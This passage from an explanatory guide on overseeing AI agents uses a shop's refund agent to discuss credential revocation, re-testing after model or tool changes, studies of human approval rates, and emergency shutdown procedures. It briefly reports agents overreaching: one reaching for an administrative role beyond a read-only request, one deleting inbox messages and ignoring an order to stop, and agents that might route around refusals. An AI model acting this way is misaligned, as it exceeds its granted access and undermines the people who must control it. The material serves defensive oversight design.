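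Revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel its **pending requests**. Zhou and Zhang point out that only the service carrying out a request can cancel it. The shop's payment system allows a hold, so the worker could stop the refund. The compensation claim was harder, because between 10:06 and 10:25 nobody knew whether it had gone through. Revocation would have prevented another attempt, but only the courier could confirm whether the first had succeeded. Until then, the shop had to assume the money might have been claimed. Before connecting an agent to any service, a company should find out whether the service can cancel requests, detect duplicates and report outcomes.

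After delivery, the courier has both tickets. The shop can ask the courier and the model's provider to delete their copies, but it can't check every inbox and backup. Kiteworks notes that a company has the same duties to notify people of a data breach whether an agent or an employee caused it.

The second email went out because revoking the refund agent's grant left the helper's own credential working. The shop needs a record of which agents passed work to which others, so that it can stop them together. If the helper also serves another team, cutting it off entirely would interrupt that team's work. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that withdraws one link between agents and lets a shared agent keep its access only while an independent authorisation remains.

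The shop stopped both agents seven minutes after the alert, which is faster than most. In the Cequence Security survey, 32% of organisations could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work.

### When to move an agent down a stage

The agent should lose access after an incident, and also after changes that make its earlier test results unreliable. The shop could use these rules:

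| Trigger | Where the agent goes | Evidence that survives | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|---|
| It discloses private data | No live access until someone finds the cause, then shadow running | Tests of limits that played no part in the failure | Clean runs, and whichever tests should have caught the failure |
| New model version | Shadow running, while the old version carries on if the supplier still offers it | Direct tests of the database's limits, the broker and the refund hold | Task results, attack tests, clean runs and attempts to identify people in the sanitised copy |
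| New tool | The closed test system, then shadow running; the version without the tool carries on | Tests of limits that the tool can't get round | Attack tests, and checks of where data can go |
| New data source | The same as for a new tool | Tests of limits on the old sources | Limits on the new source, and what it reveals when joined to the old ones |

Tests of a database's limits remain valid after a change of model because the database blocks access to the neighbour's order whichever model sends the request. Evidence about how a model chooses to act mostly doesn't carry over to a new one. In its published comparison of coding agents, Anthropic gives the exact software versions tested and warns that a newer release of OpenAI's automatic reviewer could change the results.

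A company also needs to repeat its tests of the sanitised copy when it changes models, even if the copy hasn't changed. Models differ widely in how well they identify people from a few clues, so the new one may be able to identify customers in the copy whom the old one couldn't.

An agent given a new tool may start using it for tasks it used to do another way. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. A safety check blocked the attempt.

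Keeping the old version can be risky. If the new model fixes a known weakness to hidden instructions, the shop should reduce the old version's access while it tests the replacement. Suppliers may change a model or tool without notice. Running the same 50 test claims every night would reveal some of these changes, and the contract should require notice of the others.

A rule can reduce the agent's autonomy on a single claim. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The shop could similarly pass a claim to a support worker after the broker refuses three requests.

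### How well people review requests

Many of these safeguards end with a person approving or refusing something. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Other studies find better but still poor rates.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what its user had asked for. People who reviewed every action approved 40% of those that overstepped, and about a third let the assistant read private messages. They spent an average of eight seconds on each action.

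Reviewers may also switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust.

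The usual reply is that people decide better when they face fewer, larger decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several ways to reduce the number of decisions, such as asking people to approve a batch of related actions, a whole plan, or only actions that reach outside a sandbox. The best evidence so far that this improves decisions is that Claude Code's users reject far more plans than single actions, but this doesn't show that they reject the right ones.

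In Yan's study, a second group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They faced 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 for the first group, but the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the overreaching requests they were asked about.

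That 67% partly reflects who saw the requests, because people who had chosen "never" didn't get any. But the lower blocking rate covers the whole group, so this can't explain it. Yan also assigned some later recruits directly to the group with rules, which weakens the comparison. Setting a rule for a category also differs from reviewing a complete plan, so the larger decisions companies have in mind may still work better.

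What a reviewer sees seems to matter at least as much as how often she is asked. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested requests that look harmless by themselves. For example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, without mentioning that it built the file from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

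| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers clearly made better decisions when they had more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the study was small, and after adjustment the difference between the last two rows could be zero. Even in the best condition, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The consequence statement also depends on software to detect the problem, and that software missed 11% of violations in a separate test. A reviewer who trusts the summary would probably miss those too.

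At 33 seconds each, the shop's 300 refunds take just under three hours a day to review. Reviewing six lookups per claim with the same care would take over 16 hours. Having fewer decisions gives a worker time to read, but the shop still has to show her useful information. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests telling reviewers whether they can undo an action, so the refund form could also state the deadline for cancelling.

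A reviewer's refusal must also stop the agent from taking the action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested three models on 100 retail cases each in which a reviewer rejected an action, and no model carried out a rejected action. The true rate of violations for each model could still be as high as 3.7%, and an agent that respects a refusal may look for another way to get the same result. *Guarded Commits* (2026) requires a recorded approval before an irreversible step can run. This works only if the agent has no payment credential of its own.

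### Shutting the agent down and working without it

Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A shutdown therefore can't depend on the agent following instructions. Only 21% of organisations in the Kiteworks survey could automatically cut off a misbehaving agent's access.

The shop's emergency switch should do the following, in this order:

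1. Block outgoing messages, web requests and payments, because the agent already holds customers' data.
2. Revoke the grants of the agent and of every agent it has given work to.
3. End their sessions and hold any queued actions.
4. Save the logs and the contents of the context windows for the investigation.
5. Send new claims to the support workers.

Someone also has to be allowed to stop the agent. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that when an agent does something unintended, 28% of organisations hold security or IT responsible, 25% development or engineering, and 18% the business side, while 15% are unsure. The shop should let any support worker on duty stop the agent without asking, since a false alarm means only a few hours of slower service. Restarting it should require approval from both the data owner and the security staff. A time limit on each session,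 which some US banks have also adopted, ends sessions that everyone has forgotten.

The shop should rehearse the shutdown with invented claims. Afterwards, a tester should try every credential, check that queued refunds are still queued, and record how long each step took.

It is much easier to decide to stop the agent if the shop can manage without it. Suppose a worker needs six minutes to handle a claim from start to finish. The 300 daily claims then take 30 hours, which is a day's work for four full-time workers. If the shop can spare only two, the backlog grows by 150 claims a day and reaches 750 after five days.

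The shop should decide in advance which claims to handle first, such as a report of a kettle giving off sparks. An ordinary program can tell the other customers when to expect an answer. The shop could also refund cracked items under £30 without investigating, up to a daily total. If the incident involved only customer data, the agent might still be able to explain the returns policy without access to any records.

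Support workers need a way into the order system that doesn't run through the agent's broker. They also need practice, which they could get by handling all claims themselves one morning each quarter. A shop that has cut its support team to one person because the agent works so well will be under strong pressure to switch the agent back on before anyone understands what went wrong. When the shop calculates what the agent saves, it should include the cost of keeping enough trained staff.

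The backlog is a bad first job for the agent when it returns to service, because workers with 750 customers waiting are likely to approve its drafts without reading them.
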